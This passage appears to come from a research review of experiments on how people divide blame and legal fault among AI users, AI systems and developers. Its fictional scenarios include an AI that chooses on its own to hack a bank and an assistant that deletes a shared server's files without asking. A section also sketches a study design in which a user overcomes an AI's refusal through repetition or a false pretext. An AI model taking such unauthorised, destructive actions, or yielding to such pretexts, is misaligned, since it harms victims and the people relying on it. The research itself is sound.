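Study 4 added the company that built the AI. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer has found in safety testing that the system can identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it, but releases it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the version where Brown only asks for money, the developer has failed to run adequate tests, which experts say could have revealed the problem beforehand. Brown leaves the AI unsupervised while he goes grocery shopping, although the developer says it expects users to watch over the system.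 About 80 people read each version.

| Version | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Blame: developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack; developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money; developer skipped tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants still blamed the developer heavily, only ten points less than the user who had ordered the crime. But this developer had behaved about as badly as it could without wanting the bank hacked, so its high score is weak evidence of how people would judge a developer that had tested its system carefully and trained it to refuse.

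When Brown had only asked for money, participants blamed the developer most of the three, and significantly more than the AI that had chosen to hack the bank. (A sentence in the paper's discussion seems to rank the AI first, but this conflicts with the averages and the statistical test.) This result is worse for a company than the one in the story with the criminal user, since the developer's average blame was 82 rather than 78, although that difference was not significant.

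The two developers received surprisingly similar blame. Participants thought the one that had seen the test results was much better able to foresee the harm (81 against 62), and people usually judge knowing about a danger more harshly than failing to look for it. The test results may have raised the developer's blame while Brown's criminal order lowered it by a similar amount. Study 4 cannot show whether a user's bad conduct takes blame off a company, because it always paired the criminal user with the developer that knew of the danger.

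### Whose blame falls

In the story with the criminal order, adding the developer did not lower the blame scores of the other two parties. Brown's average score was 87 without the developer and 88 with it, and the AI's was 47 without and 49 with. The average scores totaled 134 for two parties and 215 for three. People who rate each party separately seem quite willing to blame a company for its carelessness without blaming the criminal who exploited it any less.

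In Study 2, participants rated the likelihood that the loss would have happened without Brown's order at 24 out of 100. After reading that the developer had knowingly released a dangerous system, they rated it at 59. They may have thought that somebody else would have misused the system if Brown had not. They still blamed Brown as much as before.

In the story with the innocent request, Brown's blame was 36 with the developer present and 50 without. The AI's blame was 68 with the developer and 74 without, which was not a significant difference. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding a human party affects only how people judge the other humans. If that is right, a company's negligence reduces the blame people assign to an innocent user but not to the company's product.

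The evidence for this is thin. The drop in Brown's blame only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), and the effect of adding the developer did not differ significantly between Brown and the AI. The stories also differ in other ways. Brown's political campaign appears only in Study 2, and the grocery trip only in Study 4. If the trip had any effect, it should have raised Brown's blame.

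Study 5, which has no developer, gives a stronger reason for doubt. About 160 people are told that the AI consists of a language model, which works out the steps of the hack, and an acting tool, which steals the credentials and transfers the money.

| Version | Blame: user | Blame: language model | Blame: acting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 93 | 48 | 50 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 28 | 70 | 79 |

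Participants gave Brown a blame score of 28 for asking for money, lower than in Study 4, even though the story had no developer to share the blame. Across the four studies in which he makes that request, his scores were 45, 50, 36 and 28. The drop from 50 to 36 is well within the variation expected when different groups read different versions of the story. Carro and Lagnado suggest that describing the AI as two parts led participants to spread responsibility across both parts and away from Brown. They may be right, but participants could also have reacted to other changes in the wording, or the later groups may have been more forgiving.

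A compensating effect of this kind appeared in the last of the three studies by Meier and colleagues, where more blame for one party went with less for the other, whether the parties were human or machine. But in the bank story, Brown's criminal order and the developer's decision to release the system are each plainly wrong, and neither makes the other look better. People may shift blame from one party to another mainly when it is unclear who was at fault.

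Participants in Study 5 also distinguished between parts of one machine. When the AI had chosen the hack, they blamed the acting tool nine points more than the language model that directed it, a small but significant difference. Ben also scored higher than Adam, and in both cases the party closer to the harm got more blame. When Brown ordered the hack, the tool and the language model scored about the same.

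The paper also reports that splitting the AI in two made it seem less of a cause of the loss, lowering its score from 80 to 69. But 69 is the score for the language model alone. The average for the two parts is about 74, so the effect looks smaller than reported.

### What a jailbreak experiment would have to add

All five studies used versions of the same bank-hacking story, so their results may not apply to cases involving threatening messages or a suicide. The participants were all native English speakers in the UK and the US, recruited through the site Prolific. The stories also state as fact who did what, but in real disputes the company and the user may give different accounts of the conversation.

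Ratings are also free to give, and people may act differently when they have to pay to blame someone. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans judged people who could either keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. The points were worth money. Some of the people being judged had first read advice from an AI or a human. The judges could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each person, who lost three points for every one spent.

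Judges considered selfish people more responsible when the selfish advice they had followed came from an AI rather than a human. But they punished both groups about equally, spending an average of 4.3 points when the advice came from an AI and 4.4 when it came from a human. People may therefore blame humans and machines differently without being willing to act differently.

The most important limit for the question of manipulation is that nobody in the bank stories gets past a safeguard of the AI. The only protections that fail are the bank's. A jailbreak condition would have to add a refusal and something that overcomes it. It would be a mistake to add both at once, because a refusal and a lie could have opposite effects. Four versions of the story would keep them apart:

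| | The AI complies at once | The AI refuses first |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain order** | Brown orders the hack | Brown repeats the order until the AI complies |
| **False story** | Brown says the bank hired him to test its security | Brown tries a plain order, then tells the same false story |

Comparing the two columns would show how the refusal affects blame, and comparing the two rows would show how the lie affects it. The lie should lower the AI's blame if people excuse a deceived machine as they excuse a deceived person, while the refusal might raise it. If an experiment used only the top-left and bottom-right versions, these effects might cancel out, and researchers might wrongly conclude that people do not care about manipulation.

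Both additions should increase the blame people assign to Brown. Krook proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, and a refusal would be good evidence that the user knew. The experiment by Leib and colleagues also supports this prediction. Judges spent 6.1 points punishing people who had been selfish after reading advice to be generous, compared with 5.4 when there had been no advice. A user who carries on after a refusal has also ignored a warning. But Brown's blame for ordering the hack alone is already 87 out of 100, so a rating scale has little room to show an increase. Having participants spend points to punish, as Leib and colleagues did, would leave more room.

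The stories would also have to say whether Brown had a good reason. Carro and Lagnado point out that someone who orders an AI to hack a bank might be testing its safety, and that saying so could change the results. This matters even more in a jailbreak experiment, because testers and criminals use many of the same tricks.

New stories should vary the developer's conduct separately from the user's. Both developers in Study 4 had done something clearly wrong, so the new stories would need a careful developer that had never seen this trick and another that had known about it for months. If people accept the trick as an excuse for the company, Brown's lie should reduce blame much more for the careful developer than for the one that knew.

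Such a study would need more people than Carro and Lagnado had. Ratings of the developer in the story with the criminal order had a standard deviation of 29 points, so an experiment would need about 130 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Study 4 had about 80 people per version.

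## Mock jurors dividing fault for harm involving generative AI

In the bank-hacking experiments, participants could give every party, including the AI system, as much blame as they liked. American jurors often cannot, because many states have them divide the fault for a loss into percentages, and they cannot assign any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported what people do with the blame they would have given to the AI system.

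The researchers preregistered the experiment, filing their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. Each of the 199 participants, all U.S. residents, acted as a juror in two of four fictional lawsuits. In every lawsuit, a victim who has lost $100,000 sues both the user of an AI system called GenAIZ and Z Inc., the company that developed and deployed it. No user deceives GenAIZ or gets past a refusal, so the results are about careless users and, in one lawsuit, something close to misuse.

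### The training and the three phases

The researchers first told participants that an action counted as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have acted that way, the harm would probably not have happened without the action, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. For example, a pensioner who posts his Social Security number online bears some fault if a thief uses it to steal his benefits. He is not at fault for living past retirement age, even though the theft could not have happened otherwise.

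The experiment then ran in three phases:

1. Participants said whether the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system were each at fault, and divided 100% of the fault among them.
2. They did the same again without the AI system on the list.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more, while the screen showed what each defendant would owe.

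The training made the answers more like legal findings, but it also screened out some mock jurors. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 gave up. The researchers admitted only people with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rate of 99% or more on the recruitment site Prolific. A real jury usually includes people without degrees, and its members may not separate legal fault from general disapproval as clearly as these participants did.

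### Four lawsuits

In *Fake Kidnapping*, Mr. U is obsessed with a TikTok influencer, Mrs. V. He clones her voice, using GenAIZ in one version of the scenario and ordinary software otherwise, and makes recordings in which she cries that she has been kidnapped. He shares them on a fan forum whose rules forbid fake recordings of real people. A scammer downloads them and plays one to Mrs. V's husband, who pays $100,000 without calling her to check. Mr. U made and shared the recordings deliberately, but he knew nothing about the scam. The police never find the scammer, so he is not a party to the lawsuit.

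In *Weight-Loss Plan*, Mr. U asks GenAIZ for a diet for a friend and passes it on. He deliberately adds his own advice to fast one day a week, but he means to help. The friend, who knows he has a kidney condition, ignores GenAIZ's warning to see a doctor first and ends up in hospital because of the fasting.

In *Leaked Manuscript*, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to GenAIZ for feedback without asking him. Z Inc. trains GenAIZ on uploads by default. Strangers later retrieve long excerpts from it and post them online, and the author loses his book deal. The editor chose to upload the novel but didn't mean to leak it. The strangers may have come closer than anyone else in these stories to manipulating the system, but the story has no details about how they got the excerpts, and nobody is suing them.

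In *Data Loss*, the user's request is innocent. A restaurant owner asks GenAIZ to fix his slow website, and without asking him, it deletes files from a server he shares with an electronics shop. Most of the files belong to the shop, whose owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

The researchers wrote each story to produce a particular division of fault in Phase 2, which they needed as a starting point for Phase 3. The table shows those intended shares and how often participants assigned some fault to the AI system in Phase 1.

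| Lawsuit | Intended fault: user | Intended fault: deployer | Intended fault: victim | Gave the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Kidnapping | 80% | 0% | 20% | 15.6% |
| Weight-Loss Plan | 50% | 0% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Leaked Manuscript | 45% | 45% | 10% | 39.6% |
| Data Loss | 25% | 25% | 50% | 37.1% |

The average shares of fault that participants assigned were close to the intended ones in Fake Kidnapping and Leaked Manuscript. In Weight-Loss Plan, participants assigned the victim 64% of the fault, more than intended, and the user roughly a third. Hardly anyone blamed Z Inc. In Data Loss, they assigned the victim 41% and divided the rest between the user and the company.

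Among participants who judged both the Fake Kidnapping and Weight-Loss Plan lawsuits, 85% gave Z Inc. no fault for the kidnapping scam. This result doesn't establish whether Mr. U's misconduct excuses the company, because participants had read that no evidence linked the scam to GenAIZ's recording rather than to recordings from other software. The claim against Z Inc. would therefore have failed on causation even if Mr. U had behaved perfectly. To test the effect of his misconduct, researchers would need a version in which GenAIZ definitely made the recording that the scammer used.

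The Leaked Manuscript case allows a fairer comparison because the editor and Z Inc. both contributed to the leak unintentionally, and both could and should have prevented it. On average, participants divided most of the fault about evenly between them.

The path model of blame predicts an even split when two parties have the same causal role, intentions, obligations and capacities, but individual jurors often departed from the model. Nguyen and colleagues preregistered a strict rule that required higher-ranked parties to get at least as much fault as lower-ranked ones and equally ranked parties to get similar shares. Only about 45% of the divisions in each phase met it. Without the similar-shares requirement, the figure rose to 79% in Phase 1 and 78% in Phase 2, though some rise was inevitable with a looser rule.

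### Who blamed the machine

Of the 190 participants who passed the reading checks in both of their lawsuits, 69 (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one. Participants gave it some fault in 97 of 389 records, where a record is one person's answers about one lawsuit.

Nearly three-quarters of those 97 records came from two stories, Leaked Manuscript and Data Loss. In both, GenAIZ itself does the damage, by reproducing the novel or deleting the files, and the company is also partly to blame. Either fact could explain the concentration, and the experiment cannot separate them. Either way, participants were not using the AI system mainly as a scapegoat when they had no company to blame.

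Even in Data Loss, where GenAIZ decided on its own to delete the files, 63% of participants gave it no fault. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, an AI that decided on its own to hack a bank received an average blame score of 78 out of 100. The two studies involved different harms and different questions. It is easier to call a machine blameworthy than to say that it failed to exercise reasonable care, particularly when any fault assigned to it reduces someone else's share.

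Participants who blamed GenAIZ disagreed about what it is. One treated it as something like an independent contractor, giving it 65% of the fault in Data Loss because it had deleted the files without checking with anyone, and added, "I also wouldn't put separate blame on Z Inc." Another treated it as an extension of the company, giving it 35% for the same act but reasoning that it could delete files only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

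The fault participants assigned to GenAIZ was at most weakly related to how much they saw AI systems as having minds. At the end of the study, they rated from 0 to 100 how capable the AI systems they use in daily life are of planning, controlling themselves, and feeling pain and pleasure. The correlation with fault was 0.12 for planning and self-control and 0.11 for pain and pleasure, and neither differed significantly from zero.

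This is good evidence against a strong link between these ratings and legal fault. It leaves some room for a link with how people saw GenAIZ, because the questions told participants to forget about the fictional systems and think of ones like ChatGPT. Two-thirds of participants also gave zero to both pain and pleasure, so there was little variation in the ratings to compare with the fault shares.

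### Where the machine's share goes

Phase 2 removed the AI system from the list, so participants who had blamed it had to reassign its share. Nguyen and colleagues call it blame leakage when that share moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. The amount of leakage depends on where one thinks the share should have gone, and the researchers measured it against two reference points.

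The *absolute reference* gives the AI system's entire share to the deployer and leaves everyone else where they were. Suppose *a* is the AI system's percentage in Phase 1, and ΔV, ΔU and ΔD are the changes in the victim's, user's and deployer's percentages between the two phases. Then:

absolute leakage = ΔV + ΔU = *a* − ΔD

The *proportional reference* removes the AI system and scales up the other three shares until they total 100 again. Each party's benchmark is its Phase 1 share multiplied by 100 and divided by (100 − *a*). If EV, EU and ED are the amounts by which the actual Phase 2 shares exceed those benchmarks, then:

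proportional leakage = EV + EU = −ED

Three participants (P167, P099 and P033) gave identical answers about Leaked Manuscript in Phase 1: 10% to the author, 40% to Z Inc., 35% to the editor and 15% to GenAIZ. The absolute reference for Phase 2 adds GenAIZ's 15% to Z Inc.'s share, giving 10% for the author, 55% for Z Inc. and 35% for the editor. The proportional reference divides each of these three parties' Phase 1 shares by 0.85, giving 11.8%, 47.1% and 41.2%. In Phase 2, the three participants each divided fault differently.

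| Participant | Author (victim) | Z Inc. (deployer) | Editor (user) | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

P167 gave GenAIZ's whole share to the company. P099 wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and came as close to the proportional reference as whole numbers allow. P033 raised the author's share by 15 points and the editor's by 10. The formula counts all 25 points as leakage from the AI system, but the system had only 15, and P033 took the other 10 from the company.

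Across all 97 records in which the AI system had some fault, blame leaked in 71 by the absolute measure, or 73%. It went only to the user in 31 records, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. By the proportional measure it leaked in 26 of 95 records, or 27%: 13 to the user, 10 to the victim and three to both. (The researchers ignored small deviations, and left out two records in which the AI system had all the fault, because there was nothing to scale up.)

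Most of the gap comes from people like P099. Anyone who removes the AI system and keeps the other parties' shares in the same proportion will raise the user's and the victim's percentages, unless these were zero. The absolute measure counts this increase as leakage, but the proportional measure does not. The 73% therefore includes many jurors who only rescaled the remaining percentages to total 100.

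Which figure matters more depends on a moral assumption. The absolute measure fits the view that the company should answer for everything its system does, as employers generally do for the negligence of employees. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. They explore this position without fully committing to it. One of their participants was firmer, saying that if a machine cannot answer for its acts, "its creator should bear the burden."

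The proportional measure assumes that the AI system is more like a bankrupt wrongdoer. When one defendant cannot pay, American courts and statutes that reallocate the missing share usually divide it among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. In a California case, two hospital defendants...

The proportional measure can also miss blame that a company escapes. For example, the participant who did not want to blame Z Inc. separately gave GenAIZ 65% of the fault for the lost data. If the other 35% went to the shop owner (20%) and the restaurant owner (15%), scaling their shares up to total 100% gives them 57% and 43%, with nothing for the company. The proportional leakage is then zero, but the absolute leakage is 65, because 65 points of fault for what the company's product did have shifted to its customer and the victim.

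The 27% figure is also uncertain, because with 95 records the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 37%. The experiment had no comparison group that answered the Phase 1 questions twice, so some of the 26 participants may have changed their answers for reasons unrelated to removing the AI system. The experiment does show that mock jurors may or may not shift the system's share of fault to the company, so neither the company nor the victim can count on a favorable result.

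### Leakage and the moral crumple zone

The idea that people blame a nearby human for a machine's failure is older than generative AI. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person with limited control over an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

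One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because misleading readings made them think it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had let a recurring blockage continue for weeks. Early news reports still focused on human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes but argues that those mistakes were only part of the cause.

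In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to identify the victim. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to AI providers that put a human "in the loop" and then disclaim responsibility for downstream harm.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives two reasons why the nearest human takes the blame. That person's failure to step in is often the most visible cause of the harm, and that person is often the easiest to sue. Ease of suing cannot explain leakage in the mock trials, because the victim always sues the company as well.

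Leakage also differs from the crumple zone because it can shift fault to the victim, who may never have touched the AI system. A user is a crumple zone only if he had little control, like the editor who uploaded the novel and could not have stopped GenAIZ from memorising it once Z Inc. had trained on it. The man who lied to a chatbot until it wrote threats had a great deal of control, so few people would call him a scapegoat if jurors moved the chatbot's share of fault onto him. Neither leakage formula accounts for what the user did, so a high leakage rate in jailbreak cases would not by itself indicate unfairness.

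The direction affects how much money victims can collect. If P033's percentages were applied to the manuscript case and each defendant paid only its own share, Z Inc. would owe the author $30,000 and the editor would owe $45,000. Under the absolute reference, Z Inc. would owe $55,000. An editor with no savings might pay nothing, and the author would then collect $25,000 less than if the company had been held responsible for its system's fault.

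Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. The author could then collect $75,000 from Z Inc. alone. He would still go uncompensated for the 15 points of fault that P033 had shifted to him. The researchers acknowledge that their proposal does not help when blame shifts only to the victim.

### When jurors see the money

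One worry about the proposal is that jurors would invent a little fault for a rich company so that a sympathetic victim gets paid. Phase 3 tested this by teaching mock jurors different payment rules. A comparison group learned that each defendant pays its own percentage and that the victim's percentage is subtracted from the award. Everyone else learned a rule with a threshold at which one more percentage point of fault makes a large difference to the payment.

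| Rule | Where the cliff is | Rise in outcomes favouring the victim, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | The company can owe the whole award at 1% fault | 0.6 (−6.4 to 7.5) |
| Contributory negligence | The victim gets nothing at 1% fault | 2.2 (−2.3 to 6.6) |
| Modified comparative negligence | The victim gets nothing at 50% fault | 4.7 (−3.0 to 12.5) |
| Modified joint and several liability | The company can owe the whole award at 51% fault | 6.8 (−1.3 to 14.9) |

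No single rule had a significant effect, but all four together raised the proportion of outcomes on the victim's side of the cliff by 3.9 percentage points, which was just significant (p = 0.036). Only ten of 258 divisions crossed a cliff, nine of them in the victim's favour. Many participants had started too far from a cliff to be likely to cross it, but even among the 137 divisions that the researchers considered close enough, just eight crossed in the victim's favour.

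None of the few participants who crossed the 50% threshold mentioned money. One raised Z Inc.'s share in the manuscript case from 10% to 51%, assuming the company had assured the editor his data would be safe, though the story contains no such assurance. Another lowered a victim's share from 50% to 49%, called it "a small adjustment" and repeated the same reasons as before. Two more, who had explained their earlier answers in detail, gave no explanation this time.

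The result on joint and several liability is reassuring but narrow. The researchers tested the 1% cliff only with Fake Kidnapping and Weight-Loss Plan, in which participants had read that Z Inc. did not cause the harm, and few were willing to blame an innocent company. Jurors might find it easier to assign a few percentage points of fault to a company whose safeguard failed against a jailbreak, because that company is already partly involved.

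Real juries seem to respond more strongly to rules that deny recovery once the plaintiff's fault passes a threshold. Best and Donohue (2012), in *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes*, compared 823 jury findings from ordinary negligence trials, none of them about AI. Where plaintiffs can recover damages at any level of fault below 100%, juries found the plaintiff more than half at fault in 22% of cases. Where that finding leaves the plaintiff with nothing, they did so in under 8%. Nearly all of these juries probably knew the rule.

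Findings that the plaintiff was 25% or less at fault were equally common under both rules, at about 35%. Findings between 26% and 50% rose from 43% to 58% under the rule that gives nothing to plaintiffs who were mostly at fault, which suggests that juries lowered some plaintiffs' share of fault to keep it below the cutoff. Plaintiffs who were mostly at fault may also be less likely to sue under that rule, but that alone would have made every lower range of fault a larger part of the remaining cases.

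The mock jurors may have changed their percentages less because they had already committed to them. They chose the percentages before hearing about the rule, then saw them again when deciding whether to change them. A real jury that knows the rule from the start has no earlier number to revise. Each mock juror also worked alone from a one-paragraph story, with no injured person in the room and no other jurors to deliberate with.

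*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) came closer to a real trial. Mock juries of six or seven people watched a videotaped case about a teenager who suffered severe brain injuries in a collision with a food company's truck, then deliberated for up to two hours. Juries that knew a plaintiff who was mostly at fault would get nothing put more fault on the defendants and made awards more often, but their awards were smaller, so the total cost to defendants hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues fixed the loss at $100,000, so their jurors could not compensate a victim and also be lenient toward the company.

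## How much blame falls on the person who used the AI

In most experiments, using AI reduced the blame users received from other people modestly or not at all. The experiments tested versions of the idea that people might think the machine did part of the wrong, for example if a chatbot wrote a man's threats for him. The users studied were careless bloggers, bank employees, drivers and people who followed selfish advice. None of them tricked an AI system, and few meant any harm.

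### A careless blog post in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after only skimming it. Robin either writes the post by hand using information from the internet, has a standard language model such as ChatGPT write it, or uses a personalised model trained further on Robin's earlier writing.

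Some participants read that the post was full of useful information and rated Robin's credit from 0 to 100. Others read that it was full of disinformation that could harm many people, and they rated Robin's blame. The table shows how many points each rating rose or fell when Robin used a model instead of writing by hand.

| Country | Blame: standard model | Blame: personalised model | Credit: standard model | Credit: personalised model |
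|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +11.4 | +13.2 | −18.5 | −4.2 |
| United States | +5.5 | +2.7 | −24.7 | −7.2 |
| China | −3.1 | +2.2 | −11.8 | −6.7 |

(Singapore is missing because a programming error showed participants there information about language models even when Robin wrote by hand.)

British participants blamed Robin significantly more for using either model, but the differences in the US and China were not significant. The American increase of 5.5 points would have been significant without the correction for multiple comparisons, so the British result may be less unusual than it appears.

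Chinese participants also blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model than the standard one, while the choice of model made no significant difference in the other three countries. The difference in China was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for people's experience with language models and their attitudes to technology. Earp and colleagues suggest that some people may attribute a personalised model's errors to the user's own past work. That cannot explain why British participants blamed Robin almost as much for using the standard model, a result the researchers had not predicted.

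Using the standard model for a useful post reduced the credit Robin received by 12 to 25 points. Some participants said Robin had put in little effort or creativity. People earn credit through effort and skill but can be blamed for carelessness alone, so handing the work to a machine reduces their credit without reducing their blame. As one American participant put it, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

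The researchers asked only about Robin, so the study does not show whether people also blamed the model or its maker. The data are from July to September 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and opinions may have changed since.

Using AI can reduce the blame a user receives when it means that no one else is wronged. *Not All Authors Are Equal* describes an experiment in which Emma passes off a poem as her own in a contest. Participants thought that taking the poem without permission was much less immoral if it came from ChatGPT than if it came from a friend or a blog. When Emma had permission, the source made no difference to their judgment. Robin's readers, by contrast, are at risk no matter how Robin writes the post.

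### An AI system as a colleague

Robin works alone apart from the software. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines users who have an AI system as a teammate. Its four experiments had 1,801 participants. In each experiment, a team of two handles loan applications at a bank, and an internal audit finds the team responsible for a mistake. One member is always human, and the other is either a second employee or an AI system. The story doesn't indicate which member made the mistake.

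Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two teammates, from 0 (none for the first employee) to 100 (all for the first employee). In some versions, they imagined being that employee. The effect size, *d*, is the gap between the two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Mistake | Person judged | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | *d* |
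|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: discrimination | Oneself | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| Study 2: falsified client finances | Someone else | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Study 2: wrong file numbers | Someone else | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| Study 3: loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
| Study 4: discrimination | Oneself | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| Study 4: discrimination | Someone else | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

The human's share of the blame was higher with an AI teammate in all four experiments, and the seriousness of the mistake made little difference. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, but such a consistent effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

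Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human more responsible because they see the human as more autonomous. People see an AI system as working within limits set by others, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. In Study 2, having an AI teammate raised the human's share of responsibility by 12.2 points, and the human's greater perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 of them. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. Two other explanations failed: that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that people see less of a mind in it.

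The researchers call the effect "AI-induced human responsibility", which suggests that people blame the human more when the teammate is an AI. The slider cannot show this because it records only how blame is divided between the two. Suppose a participant would give the employee 60 out of 100 for blame, a human colleague also 60, and an AI system 35. She would set the slider at 50 with the colleague and 63 with the AI, although she blames the employee equally in both cases. If most people would blame an AI teammate less than a human one, that alone could produce the slider result.

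In Study 2, most observers set the slider near the middle when both teammates were human. Answers were much more spread out when one teammate was an AI, so some observers probably blamed mainly the machine. In Study 1, people who imagined working with an AI system still put slightly more than half of the responsibility on it.

### Bad advice and car warnings

The bank experiments have no employee who works alone, so they cannot show whether users are blamed less when they have an AI teammate than when they have no help. The punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues does include people who acted without help. Judges gave up about a fifth fewer points to punish selfish people who had first read advice to be selfish than to punish those who had read none, whether GPT-4 or a person had written the advice. The experiment was large enough that a difference of more than about a third of a point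 between the two sources is unlikely.

Judges did hold the person who chose slightly more responsible when the adviser was an AI. On a scale from 0 (all on the person who chose) to 100 (all on the adviser), selfish choices that followed selfish advice scored 38 with a human adviser and 36 with an AI. Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may be too small for people to pay to act on it. The question format may also matter, since judges weighed two parties when rating responsibility but considered only one when deciding on punishment. The judges knew what the advice recommended but never read it, so the experiment does not show whether unusually persuasive AI advice would excuse the person more.

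People can also assign some responsibility to an AI system that hasn't recommended anything wrong. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gives spoken instructions or vibrates the steering wheel. Participants rated their agreement that each was responsible for what happened, from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive. The assistant's rating was 47 points higher, though still 68 points below the driver's. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated the wheel made no difference.

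A follow-up with 194 people used the same crash stories but replaced the AI device with an ordinary one. The device's responsibility rating did not rise when it was active. Longin and colleagues conclude that even a basic AI assistant shares responsibility with its user and that a mechanical tool does not. Their evidence that the AI assistant shares responsibility is better than their evidence that only AI reduces the driver's. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was active. That drop was not significant in the main analysis, but the follow-up was much smaller, and the difference from the 28-point drop with the AI device could easily be chance.

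### People who judge themselves

The person who used the AI may judge their own blame differently from how others judge it. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) reports three preregistered studies with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger. That person asked Delphi, an AI system that gives moral verdicts, about keeping $8, and then kept it. Participants judged the choice on a scale from −50 to 50.

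| Delphi's verdict on keeping $8 | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −12 | −21 |
| Unethical | −18 | −13 |

People were more lenient with themselves than with Riley when Delphi had approved, and harder on themselves when it had disapproved. Dong and Bocian conclude that people use an AI system's involvement to excuse their own wrongs but not other people's.

Puzzlingly, raters judged Riley more harshly for acting with Delphi's approval than for acting against its advice. The judges in the experiment by Leib and colleagues did the opposite and punished people more for ignoring good advice. Those judges were spending real money on real people, so their result is probably the better guide to how observers behave.

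People also probably don't excuse themselves more when they work with an AI than when they work with a human colleague. In Study 4 by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants with an AI teammate put about 8 points less responsibility on themselves than on somebody else in the same position. With a human teammate, the difference was about 10 points.

People seem to act as if AI lightens their responsibility. Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, even though it took them much longer, and they gave away less than the others. Generous people were more likely to involve it, so the lower giving doesn't just reflect selfish people choosing the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that over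 80% of people cheated when they could simply set a goal for a machine, and that fewer cheated when they had to spell out rules for it.

Whether people have a choice also affects how responsible they feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, an AI system left them one, two, four or six possible actions, and the last emergency always ended in a crash. People with one action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six.

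### Why machines sometimes seem to take the blame

Some of these experiments seem to show that people blame a user less when an AI is involved, and others that they blame the user more. Much of this conflict disappears when we consider whom each study compared the user with.

| Study | The AI user is compared with | Result for the AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Longin and colleagues | A driver whose assistant is inactive | Less responsibility |
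| Leib and colleagues | A selfish person who had no advice | Less punishment |
| Leib and colleagues | A selfish person who had human advice | Equal punishment, slightly more responsibility |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | An employee with a human teammate | A larger share of responsibility |
| Earp and colleagues | A blogger who writes by hand | More blame in the UK, no significant difference in the US or China |

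Having help seems to reduce a person's responsibility, and help from a machine seems to reduce it a little less than help from a human. Robin's case does not fit this pattern, probably because relying on the AI was part of what Robin did wrong, whereas a driver who uses a warning system is taking care. Robin skims the post in every version, but publishing a chatbot's text after a quick look may seem more careless than publishing one's own text after a quick look.

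A laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) is harder to reconcile with the other findings. Decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. This may be because someone who delegates hands over the decision, whereas someone who takes advice still makes it. If so, users avoid the most blame when the machine appears to have made the decision.

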